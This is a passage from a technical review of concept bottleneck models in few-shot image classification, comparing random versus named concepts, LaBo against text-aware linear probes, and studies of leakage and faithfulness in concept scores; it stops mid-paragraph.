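Random masks are a harsher test. For cells and news, Cao and colleagues selected random sets of genes or words and treated each set as a concept. They then used the validation data to keep the masks with the highest importance scores, up to the number of concepts in the original model. The table splits COMET's gain over the prototypical network into steps, in percentage points:

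| Step | Tabula Muris, 1-shot | Tabula Muris, 5-shot | Reuters, 1-shot | Reuters, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one network to an ensemble | 2.7 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| From the ensemble to selected random masks | 10.0 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| From random masks to human-defined masks | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Total gain | 14.9 | 9.2 | 13.2 | 14.7 |

At one shot, the random masks reach 77.2% on cells and 70.1% on news, against 79.4% and 71.5% for the human-defined masks. Most of the gain therefore comes from dividing the input, even arbitrarily. The likely reason is that voting works better when the networks make different mistakes. Networks that all receive the whole input tend to rely on the same few strong signals and make the same mistakes. A network that receives only a random subset of the genes has to use whatever signal that subset contains, so it makes different mistakes. For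 the same reason, random forests, which combine many decision trees, benefit from restricting the features each tree can use.

The human-defined masks are still ahead in all four columns, and sampling of the test tasks would not easily explain any of the leads. But the margins of error don't include variation between draws of random masks or between training runs, so a lead of 0.8 points could disappear with a different draw or a second run.

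### What selecting the masks adds

These random masks went through a selection, so they are not completely arbitrary. A search through enough random sets of genes will find some that happen to distinguish cell types well, so selection can recover by trial and error part of what the Gene Ontology provides from the start. Cao and colleagues chose the human-defined masks only by their level in the catalogue and their number of genes, so the 2.2-point lead may understate the value of biological knowledge.

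It is hard to say how much the selection helped, because Cao and colleagues don't report how many random masks they started with, or how accurate COMET was with unselected masks. Their importance score is also an odd way to choose masks. It is the inverse of the average distance between examples and their class prototype, so it gives higher scores to masks on which examples look typical of their class. A set of genes that hardly vary between cells could score well without helping to tell the cells apart.

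The selection is a legitimate way to build a few-shot learner, because it didn't use the test classes and every method in the comparison already used validation data to choose its best model. But the evidence lacks an experiment with masks drawn once at random and kept unchanged, preferably repeated over many draws. Without it, the figure of 10.0 points for splitting cells at random is an upper estimate.

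### Random concepts in ordinary bottlenecks

Researchers have run similar controls on concept bottlenecks trained with ordinary amounts of data. Many of these models are post-hoc bottlenecks, which freeze a trained network and add two stages. The first stage turns the network's embedding into a score for each concept, and the second is a linear classifier that predicts the class from those scores. A concept score usually measures how far the embedding points in a particular direction, so researchers can easily replace the learned directions with random ones.

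Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested bottlenecks made of random directions on CUB, on two sets of small everyday photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and on a synthetic set of coloured shapes. They froze the random directions and trained only the final classifier. As they added directions, accuracy approached that of a model without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with learned concepts were only marginally more accurate than random ones of the same size, whether the concepts were learned from a separate labelled dataset or labelled by vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together.

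This is less mysterious than it sounds. Take the query from the first worked example, whose embedding was (1.5, 1.5), with the raven prototype at (1, 2) and the crow prototype at (3, 1). The squared distances were 0.5 and 2.5. Now replace the two coordinates with scores along three arbitrary directions:

| Direction | Query score | Raven score | Crow score | Squared difference, raven | Squared difference, crow |
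|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 2.10 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| (0.28, −0.96) | −1.02 | −1.64 | −0.12 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.30 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.49 | 1.69 |
| Total | | | | 0.88 | 3.31 |

In two dimensions, a random direction captures half of a squared distance on average, so the total over three random directions averages 1.5 times the squared distance. Multiplying the totals by 2/3 gives 0.59 and 2.21, close to the true squared distances of 0.5 and 2.5. The raven is still nearest, even though none of the three directions has a meaning.

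A trained classifier can do better than compare distances. The first two scores give the equations 0.8x + 0.6y = 2.10 and 0.28x − 0.96y = −1.02, whose only solution is the original embedding (1.5, 1.5). Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if the embeddings occupy m dimensions and the original network ends in a linear classifier, then m random directions are almost certainly enough for the new classifier to reproduce the original predictions exactly. Real embeddings often occupy far fewer dimensions than the length of the list suggests. The classifier can therefore reconstruct the embedding without using the concepts' meanings.

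With fewer than m directions, the distances are only approximately right, but the approximation improves quickly. If the directions come from a normal distribution and there are K of them, the estimated squared distance is correct on average, with a relative error of about

$$\sqrt{2/K}$$

The number of dimensions does not appear in this formula, which is the central idea of a mathematical result called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

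Suppose that the crow's squared distance from the query is twice the raven's, and that the two differences point in unrelated directions. The middle column below gives the chance that the random scores wrongly place the crow nearer. The last column is the accuracy that Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, measured on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with a bottleneck of that many random phrases:

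| Number of random directions or phrases | Chance of the wrong order | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | 63.5% |
| 16 | 9% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 3% | 84.0% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 89.8% |

The two columns measure different things, but in both, a few random concepts work badly and several dozen work well. With 512 random phrases, accuracy rose to 92.6%, compared with 94.6% for a linear probe (a linear classifier trained directly on the frozen embedding).

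### Nonsense phrases and bird pizza

To make their phrases, Wang and Paschke joined between one and five words drawn at random from a list of about 500,000 English words. They used CLIP to score each image against each phrase. For comparison, they used concepts from an existing method in which a language model proposes phrases for each class and a selection procedure picks the best. Both bottlenecks had the same number of concepts:

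| Dataset | Concepts | Random phrases | Real concepts | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 60 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 200 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 77.5 |
| TinyImageNet (objects) | 400 | 68.8 | 69.9 | 75.3 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.2 | 84.6 | 95.0 |
| CUB (birds) | 400 | 52.2 | 65.1 | 71.7 |

On the three datasets of everyday objects, meaningful concepts improve accuracy over nonsense ones by between one and two and a half percentage points. A paper that reported only the 90.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, without this comparison, would overstate the evidence for its concepts.

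Birds are different, with a gap of 12.9 points, and the distance calculation suggests a reason. If the crow's squared distance is only 10% larger than the raven's, instead of twice as large, then 64 random directions put the two in the wrong order 35% of the time, and even 400 do so 17% of the time. A general-purpose network represents bird species similarly, so a bottleneck needs many random directions to separate them, while a phrase about the right patch of colour could do so directly. The bird dataset also has only about 24 training photographs per species, which is little data for training a classifier to combine nonsense scores. Few-shot learning usually involves similar classes and few examples too, so the CUB row is probably more relevant to it than the CIFAR-10 row.

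Random words can also do well because of a flaw in how a model gets its labels. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found one in VLG-CBM. In that method, a language model proposes concepts for each class, and an object detector, Grounding DINO, looks for them in the training images. To save computation, the detector looks for each concept only in images of the class it was proposed for.

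De Santis and colleagues replaced every concept name for CUB with "bird" and a random dictionary word, such as "bird pizza". The model remained almost as accurate as the unrestricted network, which identified 76.7% of the birds, and it needed only one or two concepts per prediction. If the method assigns "bird pizza" to ravens, only photographs of ravens can carry that label, so a model that learns to detect "bird pizza" has more or less learned to detect ravens.

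When De Santis and colleagues ran the detector for every concept on every photograph, accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random names. Real names then gave slightly higher accuracy than random ones when the model used few concepts. The gap was clearer in their own bottleneck, which starts from features that a trained network already uses and has GPT-4.1 name them and label images for them. There, real names gave higher accuracy when three to five concepts accounted for 95% of a class's score, but random words did as well when it took ten or more.

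That fits the argument about reconstruction. For CUB, this bottleneck had 278 concepts, just over half the 512 dimensions of the embedding beneath it. According to De Santis and colleagues, earlier studies found that random words can match real concepts once there are about half as many concepts as embedding dimensions, if the final classifier can use all of them.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of named concepts can argue that random projections don't explain COMET's gain. Random directions at best preserve the distances in an embedding, so a prototypical network that used them would be about as accurate as before. This explains how a bottleneck can lose little accuracy, but not how a concept learner can beat the model it started from, as COMET did. The relevant control for COMET is the random masks, and the human-defined concepts still scored between 0.8 and 2.2 points higher than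 those.

Named concepts also make it easy to choose useful dimensions. In the earlier calculation, ten dimensions that held half of the squared distance between two species gave 80% one-shot accuracy, compared with 75% for all hundred. Ten random directions would hold only a tenth of the squared distance on average, which would give 58% accuracy by the same formula.

Previous classes can help a model find useful dimensions without names, as they did for the random masks. A laboratory with cells from 19 other organs can try many sets of genes and keep the best. A laboratory that has just started to label its data can't do this, but it can download the Gene Ontology right away.

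Wang and Paschke provide a rough measure of what meaning and searching each contribute. Their own model arranges the classes in a tree, separating animals from vehicles, for example, before it distinguishes cats from dogs. Each branching point has its own small set of concepts. They tested this model with random phrases, with real concepts chosen at random, and with real concepts chosen by a regression on the training images:

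| Concepts in the tree | CIFAR-10 | UCF101 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrases | 76.5 | 72.8 | 47.1 |
| Real concepts, chosen at random | 81.3 | 81.8 | 57.5 |
| Real concepts, chosen by regression | 92.3 | 85.4 | 65.8 |

The top row comes from a separate experiment, in which the full method scored up to 0.8 points lower, so small differences mean little. On birds, real concepts add about 10 points without selection, and selection adds another eight. On CIFAR-10, selection makes more difference than whether the concepts are meaningful. This supports the suspicion that selection made COMET's random masks look better than they were. It also suggests that COMET might have gained from a similar selection among its named concepts.

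The design of a model also affects how much the names matter. With 60 random phrases on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.2% for the ordinary bottleneck and 76.5% for the tree. With real concepts, it was about 91% for both. The ordinary bottleneck uses all 60 scores at once and can reconstruct much of the embedding from them. Each branching point in the tree uses only some of the scores, and those have to be useful in themselves. When Wang and Paschke divided the same 60 random phrases among more branching points, accuracy fell from 88.4% with one to 54.1% with nine. Random-word experiments therefore don't show that names never contribute to accuracy. Names contribute least in models that can use hundreds of concepts for every decision.

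Defenders also argue that named concepts help explain predictions, whether or not they improve accuracy. With COMET, a biologist can see that a cell resembles a known type in the genes for a particular function, while a random mask of equal accuracy offers only a list of unrelated genes. Most users would prefer the model that gives reasons if both were equally accurate, and the people who build bottlenecks were never mainly after a gain of one or two points.

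This reply holds only if the reasons are true, and high accuracy is not evidence that they are. The random-word version of VLG-CBM also listed a few concepts beside each correct prediction. Nobody would believe that the model recognised a bird by its "bird pizza", but the same process could produce a list of sensible names.

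## Whether the advantage survives with pretrained vision-language models

COMET and the attribute model of Zarei and Komeili were compared with small networks trained only on images from the training classes. Few-shot classifiers built in 2026 usually start from a pretrained model such as CLIP instead. CLIP's developers trained an image encoder and a text encoder on captioned web images so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. CLIP's score for how well a phrase matches an image is the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

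CLIP can classify a photograph without any labelled examples by scoring it against captions such as "a photo of a raven" and "a photo of a crow" and choosing the best match. This makes concept-based learners harder to justify, because unstructured learners can now use what people have written about ravens through the name alone, which they could not do in the older experiments.

The tests have changed too. Researchers usually label K images of every class in a dataset and have the model choose among all the classes, so a CUB task has 200 candidate species instead of five. The accuracies below are therefore not comparable with the earlier 5-way ones. The classes also may not be new to the model, since it may have seen captioned web photos of them during pretraining.

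### How LaBo turns descriptions into a bottleneck

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, introduced LaBo, the best-known bottleneck of this kind for few-shot use. It needs no concept labels:

1. The language model GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, in answer to prompts such as "describe what the raven looks like". A smaller language model cuts them into short phrases, and a filter removes the class names.
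2. A selection rule keeps 50 phrases per class.
3. CLIP scores each image against all the selected phrases.
4. A linear layer predicts the class from those scores.

The selection rule looks for phrases that distinguish the class and also differ from one another. If S is the set of candidate phrases for a class and C the chosen subset, the rule maximises

$$F(C) = \alpha \sum_{c \in C} D(c) + \beta \sum_{a \in S} \max_{c \in C} \cos(a, c)$$

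where cos(a, c) is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of phrases a and c. The second sum is large when every candidate has a close relative among the chosen phrases, so a set made only of remarks about beaks would do badly.

D(c) measures how well phrase c discriminates between classes. LaBo averages the phrase's CLIP scores over the labelled images of each class and rescales the averages to sum to one. This gives each class y a share p_y, and D(c) is the sum of p_y ln p_y over the classes. If there were only two species and "black feathers" fit both equally, its shares would be 0.5 and 0.5 and its D(c) would be −0.69. "Shaggy throat", with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, would get −0.33, so the rule ranks it higher.

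The linear layer's initial weights matter a great deal. A softmax makes each class's weights positive and makes them sum to one. At the start, each class gives equal weight to all phrases, plus extra weight to its own 50. The equal part adds the same amount to every class's score, so it doesn't affect which class scores highest. Before any training, LaBo therefore picks the class whose own phrases fit the image best on average.

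On CUB, LaBo uses 10,000 phrases and two million weights, roughly ten times as many weights as an ordinary linear classifier on the same network. Its accuracy therefore does not come from having few dimensions, which was the source of the concepts' accuracy in the earlier calculation.

### Accuracy by number of examples

Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear probe on the same CLIP model (the large version, ViT-L/14). The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over 11 datasets, which include everyday objects, birds, aircraft, food, textures and skin lesions:

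| Labelled images per class | Linear probe | LaBo | LaBo's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.7 | 63.4 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 68.1 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 72.3 | 72.1 | −0.3 |
| 8 | 77.4 | 76.2 | −1.2 |
| 16 | 81.5 | 79.1 | −2.4 |
| All | 87.4 | 85.7 | −1.7 |

LaBo's average lead over the probe is large with one image per class but gone by four. It also varies widely between datasets. At one shot, LaBo leads by 28.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 22.7 on food, but by only 6.5 on CUB, where it reaches 54.2%. On flowers it trails the probe at every number of shots, by 6.0 points at one shot. GPT-3 apparently had little information about what the flowers look like. For example, one of the top phrases for the Barberton daisy gives the city it is named after, which a photograph can't show.

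Yang and colleagues also varied the number of phrases and the way of choosing them:

| Phrases per class | How chosen | 1-shot | 4-shot | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full rule | 41.9 | 61.8 | 79.0 |
| 10 | Full rule | 58.0 | 69.9 | 84.7 |
| 50 | Full rule | 63.0 | 71.9 | 85.7 |
| 50 | Discrimination only | 61.0 | 70.9 | 85.3 |
| 50 | Coverage only | 59.7 | 70.8 | 85.6 |
| 50 | At random | 59.2 | 70.4 | 85.1 |
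| 50 | Closest to the class's images | 54.6 | 67.2 | 84.9 |

Extra phrases help most at one shot, which makes sense if LaBo is averaging them rather than treating them as separate dimensions. CLIP's score for any single phrase is unreliable, and an average over 50 is steadier. LaBo's selection rule also helps, but 50 randomly chosen GPT-3 phrases still beat the linear probe by 7.5 points at one shot, about two thirds of LaBo's lead.

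The quality of the text matters more than the method for selecting it. On ImageNet, LaBo reached 51.1% at one shot with phrases from the largest GPT-3 and 43.1% with phrases from the smallest, while the linear probe reached 42.3%. So nearly all of LaBo's one-shot lead on that dataset depended on a language model with enough information about the classes. With all the training images, the size of the language model made no difference.

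### LaBo is a linear classifier that starts from text

CLIP's score is linear in the image embedding x, so LaBo's two layers collapse into one. With t_c for the embedding of phrase c and s_yc for the weight of that phrase in class y,

$$\sum_c s_{yc}\,(x \cdot t_c) = x \cdot \Big(\sum_c s_{yc}\, t_c\Big)$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's embedding. Its vector for ravens is a weighted average of phrase embeddings. A linear probe also uses a vector for ravens, but at one shot it must learn that vector from a single photograph, while LaBo starts with 50 descriptions.

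The restriction to averages seems to help. When Yang and colleagues removed the softmax, so that the weights could take any value, one-shot accuracy fell from 63.0% to 52.7%, barely above the probe. However, accuracy also fell with the full training data, where the extra freedom should do no harm, so part of the one-shot drop may come from poorer training.

The comparison does not control for text. LaBo received several thousand words about each class, all of which GPT-3 generated from the class name, while the linear probe received none.

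He, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a partial check in *V2C-CBM*, using the same labelled images as LaBo and the same datasets except the one for human actions. Their bottleneck needs no language model. It builds phrases from common English words and keeps those that CLIP matches with unlabelled web images resembling the class. At one shot it reached 57.8% accuracy, compared with 51.8% for the linear probe and 63.0% for LaBo. At two shots it fell behind the probe, with 64.0% against 65.3%. About half of the one-shot lead over the probe therefore disappears without GPT-3's knowledge. The rest is hard to attribute to the bottleneck, because He and colleagues still used the class names to choose the web images.

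LaBo's results table also includes DCLIP, a method by Menon and Vondrick that scores images against GPT-3's descriptions without using any labelled images. With the same CLIP model, DCLIP averages 71.3% on the four datasets where both methods have results (ImageNet, CUB, food and textures). LaBo averages 59.8% on them with one labelled image per class and 70.3% with four. DCLIP keeps the class names in its descriptions and LaBo removes them, which probably explains most of the difference. Removing the names makes for better explanations, since "it looks like a raven" does little to explain why the model predicted "raven". But it leaves LaBo's one-shot accuracy well below what CLIP can achieve with no labelled images.

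### Giving the probe the class names

Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, tested the missing baseline, a linear probe that also receives text. They start from the class prototype of a prototypical network and treat the class name as one more piece of evidence about where the class lies. Suppose the images of a class scatter around its true centre with variance σ², and the embedding t of its name misses that centre with variance τ². With n labelled images whose average is x̄, the best estimate of the centre is

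$$\hat m = \frac{n\,\bar x + \kappa\, t}{n + \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

The class name counts as κ extra images, and Bensaid and colleagues found that a κ of 4 worked best for CLIP. With one image per class, the name then gets 80% of the weight and the image 20%. With 16 images, the name gets 20% and the images 80%. LaBo's lead over the text-free probe also disappears at about four images per class, as one would expect if the lead came from the text.

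Their actual classifier is a logistic regression. In the version shown below, each name's embedding is an extra training example with its own weight. The table gives mean accuracy over 11 datasets, where "small" and "large" refer to the size of the CLIP model:

| Classifier | No images | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP, names only | 65.1 | | | | | |
| Small CLIP, linear probe without text | | 45.8 | 58.0 | 68.0 | 74.5 | 78.8 |
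| Small CLIP, probe with names | | 68.4 | 71.8 | 75.1 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Large CLIP, probe with names | | 75.6 | 78.5 | 81.1 | 83.1 | 85.5 |

With one image per class, a probe trained without text is 19 points less accurate than CLIP with no training images. The probe discards most of what CLIP learned in pretraining, so beating it as a one-shot baseline proves little. Adding class names raises the probe's one-shot accuracy by 22.6 points, twice LaBo's lead over its own probe.

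The 75.6% in the bottom row is not directly comparable with LaBo's 63.4%, although both use the same CLIP model, because only six datasets appear in both averages: ImageNet, food, aircraft, flowers, textures and human actions. LaBo's one-shot average on those six is 63.1%. Bensaid and colleagues report accuracy on each dataset for three other sets of features, but not for the large CLIP. With those features, average accuracy is 2.7 to 4.9 points lower on the six shared datasets than on the full eleven. If the same holds for the large CLIP, its probe would score about 71–73% on the shared datasets, eight to ten points above LaBo. At 16 shots, the same reasoning gives 82–84%, compared with 78.8% for LaBo and 80.5% for the text-free probe.

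Other differences between the experiments look too small to close that gap. Bensaid and colleagues train on ten altered copies of each image, but on a stronger encoder this added only 0.2 points at one shot. Tuning, if anything, favoured LaBo, because Yang and colleagues chose settings separately for each dataset and number of shots, while Bensaid and colleagues used one configuration for everything.

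The difference in text is more serious. One model received class names and the other received descriptions without them, so the gap may show only that CLIP benefits more from names than from descriptions. Yang and colleagues tested LaBo with the names put back into its phrases, using a smaller CLIP model and 16 images per class. Average accuracy on five datasets rose from 70.1% to 70.8%, still below the text-free probe's 72.2%. They report no such test with one image per class, where the names should matter most.

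LaBo's one-shot lead is good evidence that text helps when labelled images are scarce, but not that a bottleneck helps. A plain probe given the class names is very likely more accurate. But LaBo, unlike the probe, provides a list of weighted phrases that a person can read.

### Newer interpretable models

Several recent papers put concepts on top of stronger pretrained models, and most of them say little about few-shot learning. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, and *AnyBottle* both train on full datasets. *Interpretable Few-Shot Image Classification via Prototypical Concept-Guided Mixture of LoRA Experts*, which introduces a model called LE-ProtoPNet, does use few-shot tasks but has no unstructured competitor:

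| Work | Pretrained model | Few labelled examples? | Baseline without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LE-ProtoPNet | DINO (images only) | Yes, 5-way with 1 to 20 shots | None |
| Tapli and colleagues | Several image encoders | No | Linear probe on the same encoder |
| *AnyBottle* | A CLIP variant, or Gemma for text | No | Black-box classifier on the same features |

LE-ProtoPNet learns 312 unnamed concepts and classifies a query by comparing the query's concept activations with the average for each new class. On 5-way CUB tasks, it reached 83.4% accuracy at one shot and 92.1% at five. The best of the other prototype-based models reached 71.8% and 86.1%.

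About half of the one-shot improvement comes from a change in how the backbone learns. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight of the pretrained network, which is risky with little data. LoRA freezes those weights and trains small additional matrices. This change alone raised one-shot accuracy from 71.8% to 78.0%, and an unstructured learner could use LoRA just as well. The model also adds features from several layers of the backbone to its concept activations before comparing images, so its decisions do not depend only on the concepts. Adding those features to the otherwise complete model raised one-shot accuracy by 3.6 points.

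The headline figures may also be too high. On miniImageNet, LE-ProtoPNet scored 81.3% at one shot with 312 concepts, but between 72.9% and 74.5% with the other four numbers of concepts tried. A jump of about seven points at a single setting looks more like luck than a real optimum. The CUB training and test sets together use 11,778 of the 11,788 photographs, leaving only ten for validation, so it is unclear how anyone could have chosen settings like the number of concepts without looking at test results. The training set also has enough images for about 160 species, compared with the usual 100.

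*AnyBottle* starts with an accurate black-box "teacher" and adds concepts to the bottleneck only where they are needed. The candidates come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an embedding as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. The procedure finds the images on which the bottleneck disagrees most with the teacher, and then the image regions that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck. From the features active in those regions, it adds the one that best accounts for the remaining disagreement, then retrains and repeats. It names the features only after selecting them, when there are just a few dozen.

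The resulting bottleneck scored at most two points below its teacher on dog breeds and skin lesions, and higher than its teacher on flowers. On five of the six image datasets, it used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear probe on the whole dictionary. With randomly picked concepts, the bottleneck needed 231 on average instead of 145, and scored 2.1 points below the teacher instead of 0.4.

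All of this depends on the teacher, and a teacher trained on one image per class would be a poor guide. A test on medical abstracts, where the teacher was a language model with no task training, gives some idea of what would happen. The bottleneck beat this teacher by 16 points but reached only 43.8%, while a linear probe on the full dictionary reached 70.9%.

Tapli and colleagues give the clearest measurement of how much accuracy a bottleneck loses on modern features. They note that many recent bottlenecks, including LaBo, consist of two linear steps and can therefore behave exactly like a linear probe, whatever the concepts are. The tests with random names had already revealed this weakness. LaBo is less affected because its softmax limits the second step. To address the problem, Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step to the concept predictor.

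With that step in place, the loss of accuracy depended heavily on the pretrained models. On 100 ImageNet classes, with an older image encoder (ResNet) and concept scores from SAIL, the bottleneck reached 85.5% and the linear probe 91.3%. With scores from another vision-language model, SigLIP, the bottleneck reached 90.1%. With the strongest encoder, the bottleneck reached 96.1% and the linear probe 96.6%. A bottleneck on good features may therefore lose very little accuracy, at least when labelled images are plentiful.

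The same seems true of models that use no labelled images. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) rebuilds each image's embedding as a weighted sum of phrase embeddings from a large bank and matches the result to the class names. On average over 12 datasets, this was more accurate than CLIP. A version with a trained final layer was about as accurate as a linear probe. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* passes both the image and the class text through named concepts and is competitive with CLIP, again without a few-shot test.

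*Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) directly addresses the shortage of examples by giving the classifier fewer weights to learn. Each class uses only its own descriptions, one for each attribute on a shared list, whereas LaBo's classifier for tigers can put weight on any class's phrases, including ones about jungles. For CUB, the list has 37 attributes, such as colour, so the classifier learns 7,400 weights instead of LaBo's two million. A new species needs no labelled photographs, because its attribute weights are an average over the known species, with more influence for those whose names have similar embeddings.

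### What a fair comparison must hold equal

The bottleneck and the linear probe should use the same backbone, down to the layer. LaBo's linear probe used CLIP's features from just before the projection into the space shared with text, while LaBo used the features after it. Differences between backbones can easily be larger than the effect of a bottleneck. On the 100 ImageNet classes, moving from ResNet to the strongest encoder raised the linear probe's accuracy by 5.3 points, while the bottleneck with SigLIP's scores lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points on those two encoders.

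The models being compared should also receive the same text. For LaBo, this means giving the probe the same 50 phrases per class as extra training examples, and comparing a second pair of models that both receive the class names. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Bensaid and colleagues ran this comparison. Matching the text matters even more for systems such as UniFGVC, in which a multimodal language model writes descriptions of the images. Those descriptions contain knowledge of birds from that model's training, so the competing probe should receive them as well.

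Annotation and other outside data belong on the same list. COMET used annotations of bird parts that competing methods lacked, and V2C-CBM used 200,000 unlabelled images.

Tuning data is easier to overlook. In LaBo's one-shot test on CUB, both models trained on 200 photographs, one per species, but their settings were chosen using a development set of 2,000, which someone with only one photograph of each species wouldn't have. The model with more settings to adjust can gain more from this set. Bensaid and colleagues tested their own probe by choosing its two settings with only as many validation images per class as training images, and no average changed by more than 0.3 points. The same check on LaBo would show how much its one-shot accuracy depends on the larger development set.

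Finally, both models need testing at several numbers of shots, since LaBo's large lead at one shot turns into a deficit by 16.

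## Whether concept scores show how the decision was made

A bottleneck can be accurate, but its explanations can still be false. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to someone who knows the subject, and faithful if it correctly identifies what the model's decision depended on. "It has a thick black beak" is a plausible reason for calling a bird a raven, even if the model relied on the branch behind the bird. The first model in the sheep experiment had this problem, since deleting a description barely affected its score.

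Concept scores can mislead in two ways. The classifier may use information that the concept names do not describe, which is called leakage. A score may also respond to the wrong evidence, for example if the score for "red wing" depends on the bird's head. A score is grounded if it responds to the evidence its name refers to. The "red wing" score can be correct for every photograph without being grounded if red wings and that kind of head always occur together.

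### How a correct score can leak

Suppose two species both have red wings, so the true answer to "red wing?" can't distinguish them. A bottleneck with soft scores might still give 0.81 to photographs of the first species and 0.84 to photographs of the second. Both scores round to yes, so the concept accuracy is perfect. The label predictor can still compute 200 × (score − 0.825), which is −3 for the first species and 3 for the second. A sigmoid turns these values into a 95% probability for the right species in each case. A user sees "red wing: yes" for both birds, but that shared answer can't be the reason the model labeled them differently.

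Corrections can also introduce errors. When a user confirms that a concept is present, bottlenecks usually replace its score with a typical high value, such as the 95th percentile of all the scores for that concept. If that value is above 0.84, confirming the red wing on a bird of the first species switches the prediction to the second, even though the user only agreed with what the model had already reported.

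Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the condition for this kind of leakage in terms of mutual information. With C_i for the true label of concept i, Ĉ_i for the model's representation of it and Y for the class, information about the class leaks if

$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)$$

If the two red-winged species are equally common, the right-hand side is 0 bits and the left-hand side is 1 bit. A concept's representation can also hold more information about another concept than its own true label does, for example if the "red wing" score also reveals the shape of the beak. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) proposes a measure for each kind of leakage.

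Soft concept scores can help a model predict the answer even when the concepts themselves are irrelevant to the task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that classifies digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data that contain no 4s or 5s. Both concepts are always false, so they carry no information about the answer, but their soft scores still helped to predict it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar result on artificial data, where a model with soft scores classified accurately although the concepts were unrelated to the classes. With hard scores, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance level for two classes.

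*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested whether each concept's score depends on the matching part of the image. It used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the maps for "leg colour" highlighted the leg. Saliency maps can mislead, so these results raise doubts about what the scores depend on but don't settle the question.

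Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the way these models train. The concept loss requires the representation z_j to predict concept c_j, but it puts no limit on what else z_j holds. In the extreme case, z_j could encode the entire photograph and still have a perfect concept loss. Their remedy adds a penalty that is essentially

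$$\gamma \sum_j \big(z_j - g(c_j)\big)^2$$

where g(c_j) is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty pushes every red-winged bird towards the same value, which closes the gap between 0.81 and 0.84.

They tested this on computer-generated scenes in which the model had to name an object's shape. They left the colours of the floor and walls out of the concepts and measured how much the representation revealed about them. A standard bottleneck removed 18% of the remaining uncertainty about these colours, and 21% of the uncertainty about the camera's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. With the strongest penalty, both figures fell to zero, and accuracy on the shapes fell from 100% to 30%, about the same as the accuracy of two models that classify from hard concepts. So the standard bottleneck had been solving the task mostly with information outside its concepts.

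On CUB, where Almudévar and colleagues used only 12 of the attribute groups, the effects were smaller. The strongest penalty reduced species accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. Measured leakage fell from 3.8% to 2.4%, but the margins of error were about one point, so it is hard to say how much the penalty reduced leakage.

### Where accuracy on CUB comes from

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published a detailed audit of bottlenecks on CUB. It starts from the two limits of CUB's labels described earlier. Species-level labels match photograph-level labels on only about 82% of pairs, and a photograph's own labels identify its species only about 37% of the time, while papers commonly report species accuracy above 70% for bottlenecks.

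A predictor that reported only the attributes visible in each photograph would match the species-level labels on roughly 82% of pairs. The standard bottleneck in the audit matched them on 95%, which it could do only by reporting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. Mistakes by the workers who labelled the photographs explain some of the disagreement between their labels and the species-level ones, but keeping only the labels they were most certain about raised the agreement to just 84%.

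The 37% is a less strict limit, because a photograph can show how red a wing is, which a yes-or-no label can't record. Saralajew and colleagues treated it as a reference point and then looked for the source of the extra accuracy.

They first checked whether the displayed scores could account for the predictions. One of their models, a concept embedding model, represents each concept as a vector and passes the vectors to the classifier, but shows the user only a score for each concept. Trained on photograph-level labels, it identified 67.5% of the birds. A linear classifier fitted to its displayed scores reached 52.2%, and one fitted to its internal vectors reached 68.6%. About 15 points of the model's accuracy therefore came from information that the user doesn't see. For a standard bottleneck, the gap was only one point.

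Rounding the scores to yes or no, a common remedy for leakage, hardly helps when the training labels describe whole species. For the standard bottleneck trained on such labels, rounding lowered the accuracy recoverable from the scores only from 69.0% to 68.5%. Each species has its own fixed list of attributes, so the yes-or-no answers alone can identify it.

Saralajew and colleagues then limited how much of the photograph each score could depend on. They replaced the usual ResNet50 backbone with BagNet, a network that computes every feature from a small square patch. The photographs were 224 pixels wide, after cropping to the bird:

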